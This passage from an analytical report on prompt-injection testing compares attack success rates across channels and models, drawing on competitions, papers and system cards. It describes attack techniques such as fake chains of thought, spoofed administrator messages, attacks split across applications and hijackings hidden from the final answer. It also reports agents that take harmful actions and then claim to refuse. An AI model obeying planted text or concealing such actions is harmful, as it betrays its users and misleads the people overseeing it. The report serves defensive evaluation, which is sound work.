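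Simulations can also produce low scores for reasons that won't apply in real use. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that agents sometimes copied a planted instruction as ordinary text. They took this as a sign that the attacks needed to be more realistic. Some agents appeared to recognize that they were in a simulation. Agents also failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, often through errors with the tools. The exercise ran each combination of model and language only once, on 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks.

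A developer can still use attacks built for an old channel to test a new one. CAISI's Workspace attacks also worked in environments other than those used to develop them, so moving a successful email attack into a simulated web page is a sensible early check. If the attack works there, the developer has found a real weakness. A failure may only mean that the attack doesn't suit web pages, so the red team still has to write attacks for the new channel and revise them against the agent's responses.

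## Does the channel matter? A public competition and experiments that compare channels

Several studies from 2026 suggest that models respond differently to planted text depending on where they find it, so GLM-5.2's perfect score on emails, calendar events and documents may not hold for web pages. However, most of these studies compare channels that also differ in the attacks, the tasks or the harmful actions available.

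### A public competition in three settings

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan AI. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for prizes totalling $40,000. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, co-wrote the paper, as did staff of UK AISI and CAISI.

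The organizers wrote 41 scenarios in three settings. Tool-use agents (18 scenarios) used text-based tools for shopping, health care, finance and similar tasks. Coding agents (15) edited software projects. Computer-use agents (8) looked at screenshots and operated a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a task. The participant could read the conversation so far, knew which harmful action to aim for, and wrote text for one fixed place, such as an email body or a code comment. The model always received that text, so the success rates measure how often an attack worked once it had reached the model.

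An attempt was any distinct text that a participant tried on a model in a given scenario, including practice runs never submitted for judging. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 4.82% in tool use, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. With so many attempts, these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But each setting had its own scenarios, and computer use had only eight, so a few easy or hard ones could have shifted its rate.

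The three averages also cover different sets of models. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta's SecAlign-70B cannot process images, so they took part only in tool use and coding. Kimi K2 had an overall rate of 4.8%, well above the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the computer-use average with a rate of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% in tool use. Dziemian and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.5 as the only model that was not weakest in tool use (0.6%, against 1.1% in computer use), but by their figures Gemini 2.5 Pro was another exception.

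The choice of model mattered much more than the setting. Overall rates ran from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold range, while the highest rate for a setting was less than twice the lowest. (These were all 2025 models, and most had their reasoning mode switched off.)

Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound, because participants knew more about the agent's conversation than a real attacker would. That is a fair reason to expect lower rates from real attackers, but the average includes beginners and practice runs, so an expert could exceed it. The organizers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally surround some of the models, so the competition did not measure finished products.

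### Attacks that leave no sign in the answer

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it did harm and stayed hidden. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer gave any sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The planted text leads the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

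Concealment weakens every safeguard that relies on the user noticing a problem. OpenAI counted on Codex users to spot harmful changes during review, and on ChatGPT agent users to watch the agent work in sensitive accounts. Most agents also keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

The competition gives a rough idea of how many hijackings a user could catch from the answer alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In about 53% of those, the final answer also passed the check, meaning it showed no sign of the hijacking, so about 8.5% of all attempts succeeded on both counts (0.16 × 0.53). For Opus 4.5, the share of harmful actions that passed the check was about 24%. Users who caught every hijacking that left a sign in the answer, and no others, would catch about half of those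 of Gemini 2.5 Pro and three quarters of those of Opus 4.5, often after the agent had already sent the email or moved the money.

A refusal in the final answer can mislead users too, because they would reasonably assume that the agent had not acted. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's developer kits often made harmful tool calls and only then refused.

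Asking the user before the agent acts avoids that problem, but a hijacked agent can influence the user's decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, simulated a seller who could write only the text about its own product and knew nothing about the user. The seller used that text to instruct a shopping assistant running GPT-5 to relate the product to whatever information it had about the user's needs. Simulated users made the final decision in every case, and the share who approved the product rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three test environments. Real people may be harder to persuade.

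### The same text in different places

The competition let participants write a new attack for each scenario, so it could not separate the effect of the channel from that of the wording. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built test environments for coding, general tool use and office work, with 30 ordinary tasks and 24 harmful goals. For each goal, they kept the wording fixed and planted the text in different places (36 in all), including project files, web pages, reviews, emails and chat messages. They counted only the runs in which the agent had read the text, so differences in exposure could not explain the results.

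An agent running GPT-5.4 followed planted text 2.6 times as often, on average, when the text was in a project's documentation (a README or TODO file) as when it was in the project's code or data files. The table gives the rates for four of the seven coding goals and includes two other places that Guo and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Where the text was | List every file | Add an insecure database query | Copy the system's account file | Write biased selection code |
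|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code files | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Data files | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |

The average of 2.6 comes mostly from the first two goals. For the biased code goal, code files were instead the most effective of the project's files. For the three goals not shown, no project file had a rate above 2%. The advantage of documentation over code with GPT-5.4 therefore depended on what the planted text asked for.

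The tool-description row matters to anyone who lets users connect third-party tools. A tool description is the text a model reads to learn what a tool does and how to call it. If an outsider supplies the tool, its description is untrusted input. GPT-5.4 followed instructions placed in tool descriptions almost every time for five of the seven goals.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether reading order could explain the differences. They ran one office task with its four sources in all 24 possible orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. Success rates varied between 3.5% and 6.8% depending on when the agent read the planted text, with no clear trend. In Rashidi's experiment, text in later tool results succeeded much less often, mainly because the agent often finished before reaching it. Position within a document mattered in some tests. With GPT-4o, text succeeded 51.2% of the time at the end of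 a document and 39.5% at the start, while for GPT-5.4 in coding the two rates were almost equal.

The most vulnerable channels differed between agents. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to shared documents and calendar entries. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro often obeyed text planted in README and TODO files when it read them, but it opened those files in fewer than 5% of runs, so an attacker would gain little by planting text there.

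GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models in the study resisted the fixed text almost everywhere. GPT-5.6 followed it in 0.6% of exposed runs in coding and never in the other two environments. Opus 5 never followed it in coding or tool use, but did in 2.6% of runs in office work. Grok 4.6, which is newer than Opus 5, still followed it in 14.4% of exposed runs in coding and 6.6% in office work. The low rates for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 make it hard to compare channels, and they come from text that nobody had adapted to these models. GPT-5.4 had also looked safe in tool use, at 0.3%. Guo and colleagues then trained an automated attacker against GPT-4o and used its attacks on GPT-5.4 in 30 new cases. The attacks succeeded in 33.3% of these cases, while three standard attacks failed in all of them.

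### Tools, skills and combined attacks

Chen and colleagues compared broader kinds of channel. Their automated attacker could plant text in the user's prompt, in tool descriptions, in skills (packaged instructions that teach an agent a task) or in the environment, meaning the emails, documents and pages that the agent reads while it works. It revised each attack up to ten times against an agent running GPT-5.1. The researchers kept attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged against eight other combinations of model and agent software. The results for two of these were:

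| Where the attack was | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Google's kit with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 31.7% | 48.2% |
| Tool | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| Skill | 27.8% | 83.3% |
| Environment | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Skill and tool | 43.6% | 64.1% |
| Environment and tool | 32.1% | 65.0% |

Environment attacks succeeded least often against both agents. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's kit had a similar gap, with attacks succeeding 83.3% of the time through skills and 22.2% through the environment. Chen and colleagues infer that agents treat skills and tools as part of themselves and the environment as something external. That fits the high rates for tool descriptions in Guo and colleagues' experiment. But the exact rates for skills are uncertain. Every skill percentage in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 18, so there may have been only 18 such attacks. If so, the true rate behind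 the 83.3% could plausibly be from about 59% to 96%.

Attacks that combined channels often had higher success rates. For GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's kit, the rate was 50.1% for tools alone and 65.6% for tools and environment together. With Gemini 3 Pro, however, the rate was higher for skills alone than for skills and tools together. Each row contains different attacks with different goals, so these comparisons don't measure what a second channel adds to the same attack.

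In one attack, the attacker planted text in several applications. Each piece looked like an ordinary chore, and only the full set led the agent to pay the attacker. A red team that tested each application separately would have found nothing wrong, so a developer who opens a new channel needs to test attacks that combine it with the channels already open.

Chen and colleagues' test also hides part of the difference between channels. The attacker wrote separate text for each channel, and the test contains only attacks that had already worked on GPT-5.1. Suppose the attacker succeeded with nine goals in ten through skills but only one in ten through email. The test would leave out the nine failed email attacks, so the published rates would understate how much harder email was to exploit.

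### Claude Opus 4.8 in three settings

Anthropic has published separate attack success rates for several settings since at least February 2026. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. The article described this as the same attack moved from one setting to the other. If so, the channel would appear to determine whether the attack succeeds.

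The May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 suggests another possible reason for the zero. Anthropic says that Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, could not find successful coding attacks against Anthropic's latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger version. In coding, that version succeeded in about 7% of single attempts against Opus 4.8, almost the same rate as a different version of Shade achieved in computer use.

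| Setting | Attacker | Test cases | Model alone, with thinking | Model alone, without thinking | With safeguards and thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, retrained for this test | 40 | 7.03% | 17.44% | 2.09% |
| Computer use | Shade, version used for Opus 4.7 | 14 | 7.14% | 6.21% | 5.11% |
| Browser | Professional red-teamers | 129 | 31.5% | 17.8% | 0.5% |

Some press summaries give attack success rates of about 7% to 31.5% before safeguards, which matches the card only for the model with thinking turned on. Without thinking, the rates range from 6.21% to 17.8%, and the rate for coding is almost the same as for the browser. The browser test counts only attacks that the model viewed. For ordinary tool use, the card's text gives no single-attempt rate. It gives only the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts finds a working attack in a set of older attacks, which is 9.6%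 with thinking.

The safeguards reversed the order, preventing about 98% of the successful browser attacks, 70% of the coding attacks and 28% of the computer-use attacks. The browser went from by far the highest attack success rate with the model alone to the lowest in the protected product. A developer who looked only at the rates for the model alone would restrict the browser and might leave open computer use, where the safeguards helped least. Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from its computer-use safeguards against an attacker with 200 attempts, although 14 cases are too few to detect a modest one.

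These rates can't establish that web pages are a more dangerous channel than code for Opus 4.8. Human professionals created the browser attacks, while software generated the other two sets. Gray Swan trained its coding attacker on the same 40 scenarios Anthropic used for the test, which would tend to raise the coding rate. The red-teamers had developed their browser attacks against Opus 4.7, which may have lowered the browser rate for Opus 4.8.

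Few other developers publish enough to allow even this much comparison. According to a VentureBeat survey of safety documents, Anthropic published injection tests for four settings, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card covered only connectors, and Google published no such tests for its Gemini 3 models.

### Why one channel may be weaker than another

A model may follow instructions from some sources more readily than from others. Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because they kept the text, the goal and the agent's tools the same within each task and counted only text that the agent had read. They call the pattern a "trust region effect", but acknowledge that they inferred trust from behaviour and did not measure it inside the model. A request for new code might also look more natural in a TODO file than in a table of data, and the experiment can't separate this explanation from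 trust in the source.

An attacker can also write more freely in some channels. A web page can hold long passages, formatting and images, while a bank transfer may allow only a short note. None of these studies varied the amount of space while keeping everything else fixed. Guo and colleagues did vary the wording in a fixed place, and in one test, replacing a standard attack on GPT-4o with a trained attacker's text raised the success rate from 34.7% to 62.7%. A channel that limits wording may therefore be safer even if the model is just as likely to follow a given instruction there.

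Channels also differ in the actions they make available to the agent. Anthropic says browser agents are exposed partly because they can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. In Guo and colleagues' coding test, the harmful goal mattered even more than the location of the text. Instructions in the README file to list files succeeded 86% of the time, while instructions there to delete the account file never succeeded. Moving the instructions to list files into a code file lowered their success rate from 86% to 19%. Chen and colleagues also found lower rates in payment and travel services than in email and messaging, and they suggest that agents take more care with money.

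The competition and the Opus 4.8 card can't distinguish between these explanations, because the scenarios, the attacks and the possible actions all changed with the setting. A developer can still use their rates to see how a particular agent performs in a particular setting, but the rates are less useful for predicting what will happen when the same agent is connected to something new.

### Using one channel's result for another

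Results in one channel partly predict results in others. On Anthropic's tests with thinking turned on, Mythos Preview had the lowest single-attempt attack success rate of four models in coding, computer use and the browser, and Sonnet 4.6 had the highest in all three. Opus 5, released in July, improved on Opus 4.8 in all three as well. Training against injection seems to help across channels.

But the order of the two models in between depended on the setting. In computer use, attacks succeeded about 15 times as often against Opus 4.8 (7.14%) as against Opus 4.7 (0.46%). In the browser, they succeeded less often against Opus 4.8 (31.5%) than against Opus 4.7 (40.0%), though the red-teamers had tailored those attacks to Opus 4.7. A developer who used the computer-use results to choose between the two models for a browser agent could have picked the wrong one, even though both tests involve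 reading a screen.

Some attacks also work across settings. One family of nearly identical attacks in the competition worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Only 18 scenarios involved tool use, so the family must have worked in at least one other setting. Yet the most effective strategies usually differed by setting, and only one strategy ranked in the top three in more than one setting.

A red team also can't rely on guessing which channel is weakest. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick the most promising place for a fixed attack on a tool-use agent. With one try per case, attacks in the places it picked succeeded 42% of the time. A simple ranking of places by their success rates in earlier tests did better, at 53%.

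## Automated attackers: OpenAI's tests of Atlas and GPT-Red

A red team that has to write new attacks for every channel and model soon runs short of skilled people. OpenAI has tried to get around this by training language models to write the attacks. In December 2025 it described an attacker aimed at the agent in its Atlas browser. In July 2026 it described a much larger one, GPT-Red, whose attacks it had also used to train its GPT-5.6 models.

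### Training a model to attack

Both attackers learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The attacker writes planted text, a copy of the target agent reads it during a task, and a program or another model checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write text similar to what worked.

An attacker rewarded only for success can do well by rewording one trick that works, as the automated red-teamers PISmith and RL-Hammer did. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier automated methods usually produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both.

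Long attacks pose a different problem. If the agent has to take twenty steps before any harm occurs, an attacker that sees only a pass or fail at the end can learn little about which part of its text went wrong.

### The Atlas attacker

OpenAI dealt with the second problem by letting the Atlas attacker test planted content in a simulator before committing to a final version. The simulator models how the browser agent would behave on encountering the content, then returns the agent's reasoning and all its actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the text and can repeat the process several times.

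OpenAI's own attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show outsiders. This helps it find weaknesses, but its success rate would not be an estimate of an outside attacker's.

OpenAI reports that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in reports from outside researchers.

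In OpenAI's published example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, treated it as authoritative and instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. A safeguard against sending data to strangers might not have helped, because the letter went to someone the user knew and didn't need to contain anything secret.

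When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated version of the agent's model to resist it, prioritizing the attacks that still work. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve its monitors and the safety instructions in the model's context. OpenAI had released a model retrained this way to all Atlas users by December 22, when it published its account.

Atlas had been public since October, however, so until the update arrived, people were using an agent that these attacks could beat. OpenAI had worked on the agent's defences long before launch and was still finding serious attacks two months after it. Testing after launch can shorten the time that users are exposed to a weakness, but it comes too late to inform the developer's decision to open the agent to untrusted input.

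OpenAI gave no attack success rates for the old model or the retrained one, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will never be fully solved.

### GPT-Red and its defenders

The Atlas attacker had one kind of target. For GPT-Red, OpenAI used self-play, training an attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

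Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of documents. The training software picks a place for the attack, usually a single tool result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing an access key. GPT-Red normally sees the user's latest message and the content it will alter. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them, but only the final attack counts. The software checks that this attack follows the rules of the exercise, inserts it and lets the defender continue the task.

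GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and reaches its goal. An invalid attack earns nothing, which discourages GPT-Red from altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

The second condition requires the defender to finish the task despite the planted instructions, so the defender can't earn its reward by refusing to open any document that might carry an attack.

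As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Early in training, it mostly wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it produced what Wallace and colleagues call a "fake chain of thought", text that imitates the target's own reasoning so that the target mistakes the attacker's conclusions for its own.

Training against several defenders also reduced the repetition that Beutel and colleagues described. With only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker was tailoring its text to each target.

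OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

### 84% against 13%

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from Gray Swan's public competition. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

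Some of that gap comes from being able to practise on the target. When GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The testing tool can return the target's complete run, its word probabilities and verdicts from judging models, far more than an outsider attacking a product would normally see.

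OpenAI doesn't give the number of scenarios or say how much effort went into the 13%. An expert who spent a day on a scenario would be a very different opponent from a participant who spent five minutes. The target, GPT-5.1, was also an old model by July 2026. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss.

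A much cheaper system also did well on this competition's scenarios. PIMiner, the attacker that Wang and colleagues built for *Agent Against Agent*, doesn't train a model. It keeps a library of written strategies, with notes on which targets and tasks each one suits and when it fails. For each new case, it picks the most relevant strategies and revises its attack up to about ten times. After each test, whether the attack succeeded or failed, another model updates the library.

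PIMiner succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13 of 21 test cases from the competition (61.9%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 82%, and OpenAI's recreated scenarios may have been easier or harder. In these tests, PIMiner could see only the agent's final answer and whether the attack had worked.

Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, said in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that it would not be easy for someone else to train a comparable attacker. He is probably right about matching GPT-Red, but PIMiner's results suggest that a university group with a far smaller computing budget than OpenAI's can build an attacker that often beats a 2025 model.

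### From a simulation to a live agent

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulated copy to practise on, but had incomplete information about the model and software behind the real agent.

GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to have Vendy order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. After practising on the copy, it attacked the live agent and achieved all three. The attack used false information to make the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and in July new safeguards were being tested.

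The case supports testing a simulated channel before opening the real one, a practice that staged releases depend on. GPT-Red developed the attack on an imperfect copy of the agent, and the attack still worked on the live one, so a developer who finds a working attack in a sandbox has good reason to expect the product to be vulnerable. The test covered one agent and three goals, which are too few to establish a success rate. Vendy also takes messages straight from customers, so the case is closer to direct injection than to text hidden in a web page.

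GPT-Red's advantage over GPT-5.5, an untrained attacker, was clearest on hard tasks. In ten data-theft scenarios against a Codex agent running GPT-5.4 mini, the two made similar progress on the easy ones. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A developer who tested with GPT-5.5 alone might have concluded that the agent was safe in the remaining scenarios.

### What the 0.05% measures

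OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure doesn't cover text planted in web pages, emails or files, which is the danger that a new input channel brings.

OpenAI published the success rates of indirect attacks in an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported averages of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three versions of GPT-5.6. The rate against Sol is about 75 times the rate for direct attacks.

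The 0.05% mainly measures how well GPT-5.6 resists the kind of attacks it had also trained on, those from GPT-Red. A different attacker might succeed more often. OpenAI ran several other tests, and the failure rates vary enormously. Some of the figures below are calculated from the share of attacks the model resisted.

| What GPT-5.6 faced | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
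| Indirect attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | 3.77% |
| Direct attacks using a fake chain of thought | 4.1% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The "under 23%" comes from MIT Technology Review, which reported that more than 90% of the same attacks had worked against GPT-5. For the last row, Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some sets of tasks and all of agentic coding. This is a much harder test of whether the training carries over to new situations. Grading errors account for some of the failures, so the true rates may be lower.

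The zero for human attacks comes from a fixed set of attacks written in 2025. Nobody had revised them to beat GPT-5.6, so the result has the same weakness as the zeros on Anthropic's retired browser test.

The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found an attack that worked, while the 3.77% is the average success rate of individual attempts, so comparing them doesn't show that the newer model is 22 times as safe. An attacker who fails 26 times and succeeds on the 27th has a success rate of about 3.7%, but has still broken the scenario.

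All these tests target the model without the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, which would probably stop some of the attacks.

### GPT-6 Astra

The success rate of indirect attacks fell again with OpenAI's next flagship model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the GPT-Red tests, up from 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier 3.77%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, and OpenAI considers the direct-attack test saturated. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests, one of connectors and one of search and function calls, because recent models rarely fail them.

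That is a large improvement, beyond what GPT-5.6 achieved with the same general method. But OpenAI continued to train Astra against an automated attacker, so its score on the GPT-Red tests has the same weakness as the earlier 0.05%.

OpenAI handled this better in the card's jailbreak tests of Astra, where half of the fixed attack prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. A model that resisted only the familiar attacker would do noticeably worse on that half. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar split for its internal prompt-injection tests, where it would be just as useful.

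### What automation adds to staged testing

Human red-teaming exercises take time to design and run, and OpenAI argues that they cannot produce enough varied attacks to train a model on. An automated attacker can produce them in bulk. Developers can also rerun it whenever they change the model, add a tool or relax a restriction.

Using the same automated attacker repeatedly also makes models easier to compare. OpenAI ran GPT-Red in the same scenarios against each of its models from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the attacker's success rate fell with each new model. A human team would have learned from the first round and attacked the second model with more skill, so a change in the rate could have come from either the attackers or the model. A frozen copy of an automated attacker starts each round with the same skill and, unlike a fixed list of attacks, can still adapt to its target.

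OpenAI's method of building test environments also works for a channel that has not opened yet. Developers already write practice tasks to teach a model to use a new tool, and OpenAI turns such tasks into attack tests by letting GPT-Red alter one tool result partway through. A developer could therefore start attacking a mail or calendar connector as soon as its practice tasks exist, well before any customer has it.

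Repeated attempts help an attacker more when it can learn from them. In a separate experiment with direct injections, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker the same number of queries either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could learn from each response. The attacker succeeded in more cases with the sequence, and the difference grew with the number of queries. A test that repeats the same attack 100 times is therefore weaker than one in which the attacker revises the attack between attempts.

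### What a trained attacker may miss

In November 2025, Anthropic said that human experts find more creative attacks than automated systems do. OpenAI's 84% figure is consistent with this, because it measures how many given scenarios GPT-Red could break, not whether it could think of new kinds of scenario. An automated system could score well on that measure with a few strong techniques.

The fake chain of thought is OpenAI's best evidence that GPT-Red can also be inventive, since OpenAI's researchers had not seen the technique before. But an outside team told MIT Technology Review that it had developed a very similar attack around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the technique first, but even if it did, the team found the idea without GPT-Red's help.

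Anthropic's later browser test also favours people, though not conclusively, since the environments and grading changed along with the attackers.

Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red had less training with images and with attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. MIT Technology Review describes both as weaknesses and notes that human attackers would have few problems with a back-and-forth exchange. GPT-Red can produce image attacks, such as a convincing receipt with a false web address on it, but OpenAI has not published a success rate for them.

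Both gaps matter for agents that companies are already releasing. A browser agent that works from screenshots reads images at nearly every step, and ChatGPT agent's weakest published scores were in its visual browser. An agent that answers email may exchange many messages with the same stranger. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reported that human testers would keep covering these areas.

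The rules of the exercise created other limits. GPT-Red could alter only one tool result or a small set of files in each task, so its training did not include attacks like the one Chen and colleagues found, which combined several harmless-looking pieces in different applications. Wallace and colleagues also assumed that an attacker cannot change privileged files such as AGENTS.md, an assumption that is reasonable for many users but not for every project that accepts outside contributions.

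A simulated environment can also leave out the real weakness. An attacker practising against imitation websites could have discovered the gap Rehberger found in Codex's allowlist only if the simulation's designers had thought to include it.

PIPETTE, an independent 2026 system from He and colleagues, aims to keep an automated attacker from repeating itself. It breaks each successful attack into reusable components and gives the attacker an extra reward when the components already on record can't explain a new success. Across three models, agents trained on the resulting attacks were fooled by between 0% and 10% of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, and they completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. These were small research models, so the method still needs to be tested at OpenAI's scale.

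The other system keeps the planted text fixed and varies the user's requests. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent whose mailbox, documents or web sources may already contain hidden instructions. A program lists the agent's tools, writes realistic requests that would make the agent read from each source, and revises them based on what the agent retrieves. When the program finds planted text, it temporarily blocks that route so that the search tries others.

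PI-Hunter therefore looks for exposure, whereas GPT-Red is trained with the attack already inserted where the agent will read it. A red team could use a tool like PI-Hunter to learn which everyday requests bring a stranger's text into the model's context, then one like GPT-Red to find out what an attacker could achieve there. People can also direct GPT-Red's search. OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a human has invented and has it look for all the variations.

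## What happens after a channel is open: attacks found on the web and by outside researchers

Most of the attack success rates above come from tests that used content written by red teams. Once a developer opens a channel, the agent also reads whatever strangers have put there. Researchers have started to search public web pages for planted instructions, and outsiders have demonstrated attacks on several released products.

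### Searching 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They added 3,346 pages and server responses from Censys and Shodan. These search engines for internet-connected machines can find servers that no web page links to.

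The researchers collected phrases typical of prompt injection from earlier research and varied the wording, which gave them 3,963 phrases to search for. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, judging near-identical ones as a group, and kept only text that served as an instruction to an AI system. They confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 matches.

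In Common Crawl, 57% of the matches were not real injections. A safeguard that blocked pages containing these phrases would have raised more false alarms than true ones.

The confirmed cases in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million, across 285 hosts. Site operators wrote 81% of these cases, and only 1.8% came from visitors, for example in comments. Across all three sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, so most of this text is stock phrases that people have copied many times.

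### What the planted text was for

A case could have more than one aim, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. They are calculated from the study's counts.

| Aim | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Expose AI bots, for example when they fill in a form | 3,096 | 20.1% |
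| Override the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.08% |

Only 13 cases involved data theft, although it is one of the main goals in red-team tests, and nine of those asked only for the system prompt. Another 157 cases contained commands meant to cause damage, such as deleting files or a database.

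Site owners wrote many of these instructions to keep bots away, not to attack the agent's user, but the agent still has to get past them to finish ordinary tasks on those sites.

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl and reported similar results in April 2026. It found pranks, search promotion, attempts to deter bots, and a small number of crude attempts at theft or destruction. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

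### How often models followed it

To test whether the planted text worked, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections and asked 13 language models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted text in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The two closed models, both from the GPT family, followed it in 5 of their 800 runs.

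The success rate varied widely with the format. It was 3.9% when the models received only the page's text, 1.1% when they received its HTML code, and 0.2% when they received the server's full response. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the code helps a model notice that the text was hidden, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence on the page. The longer formats also exceeded some models' limits, which caused 20.3% of the HTML runs to fail. Leaving those runs out raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so the failures probably explain little of the gap between HTML and plain text.

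The models had no tools, so the experiment measured only whether planted text could change a summary, not whether a current agent would go on to send data or delete a file. The 1.6% figure also gives each distinct injection equal weight, however many pages carried it, so it isn't the chance that a randomly encountered injection will work.

Even so, the attack text on public pages looks weaker than what red teams write. Nobody had adapted it to a particular model. Anthropic's professional red-teamers had far more success against Opus 4.5, although the tasks and models were different. A developer who tested only with text collected from the web would be preparing for an attacker much less skilled than a professional red-teamer.

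### What a count of public pages leaves out

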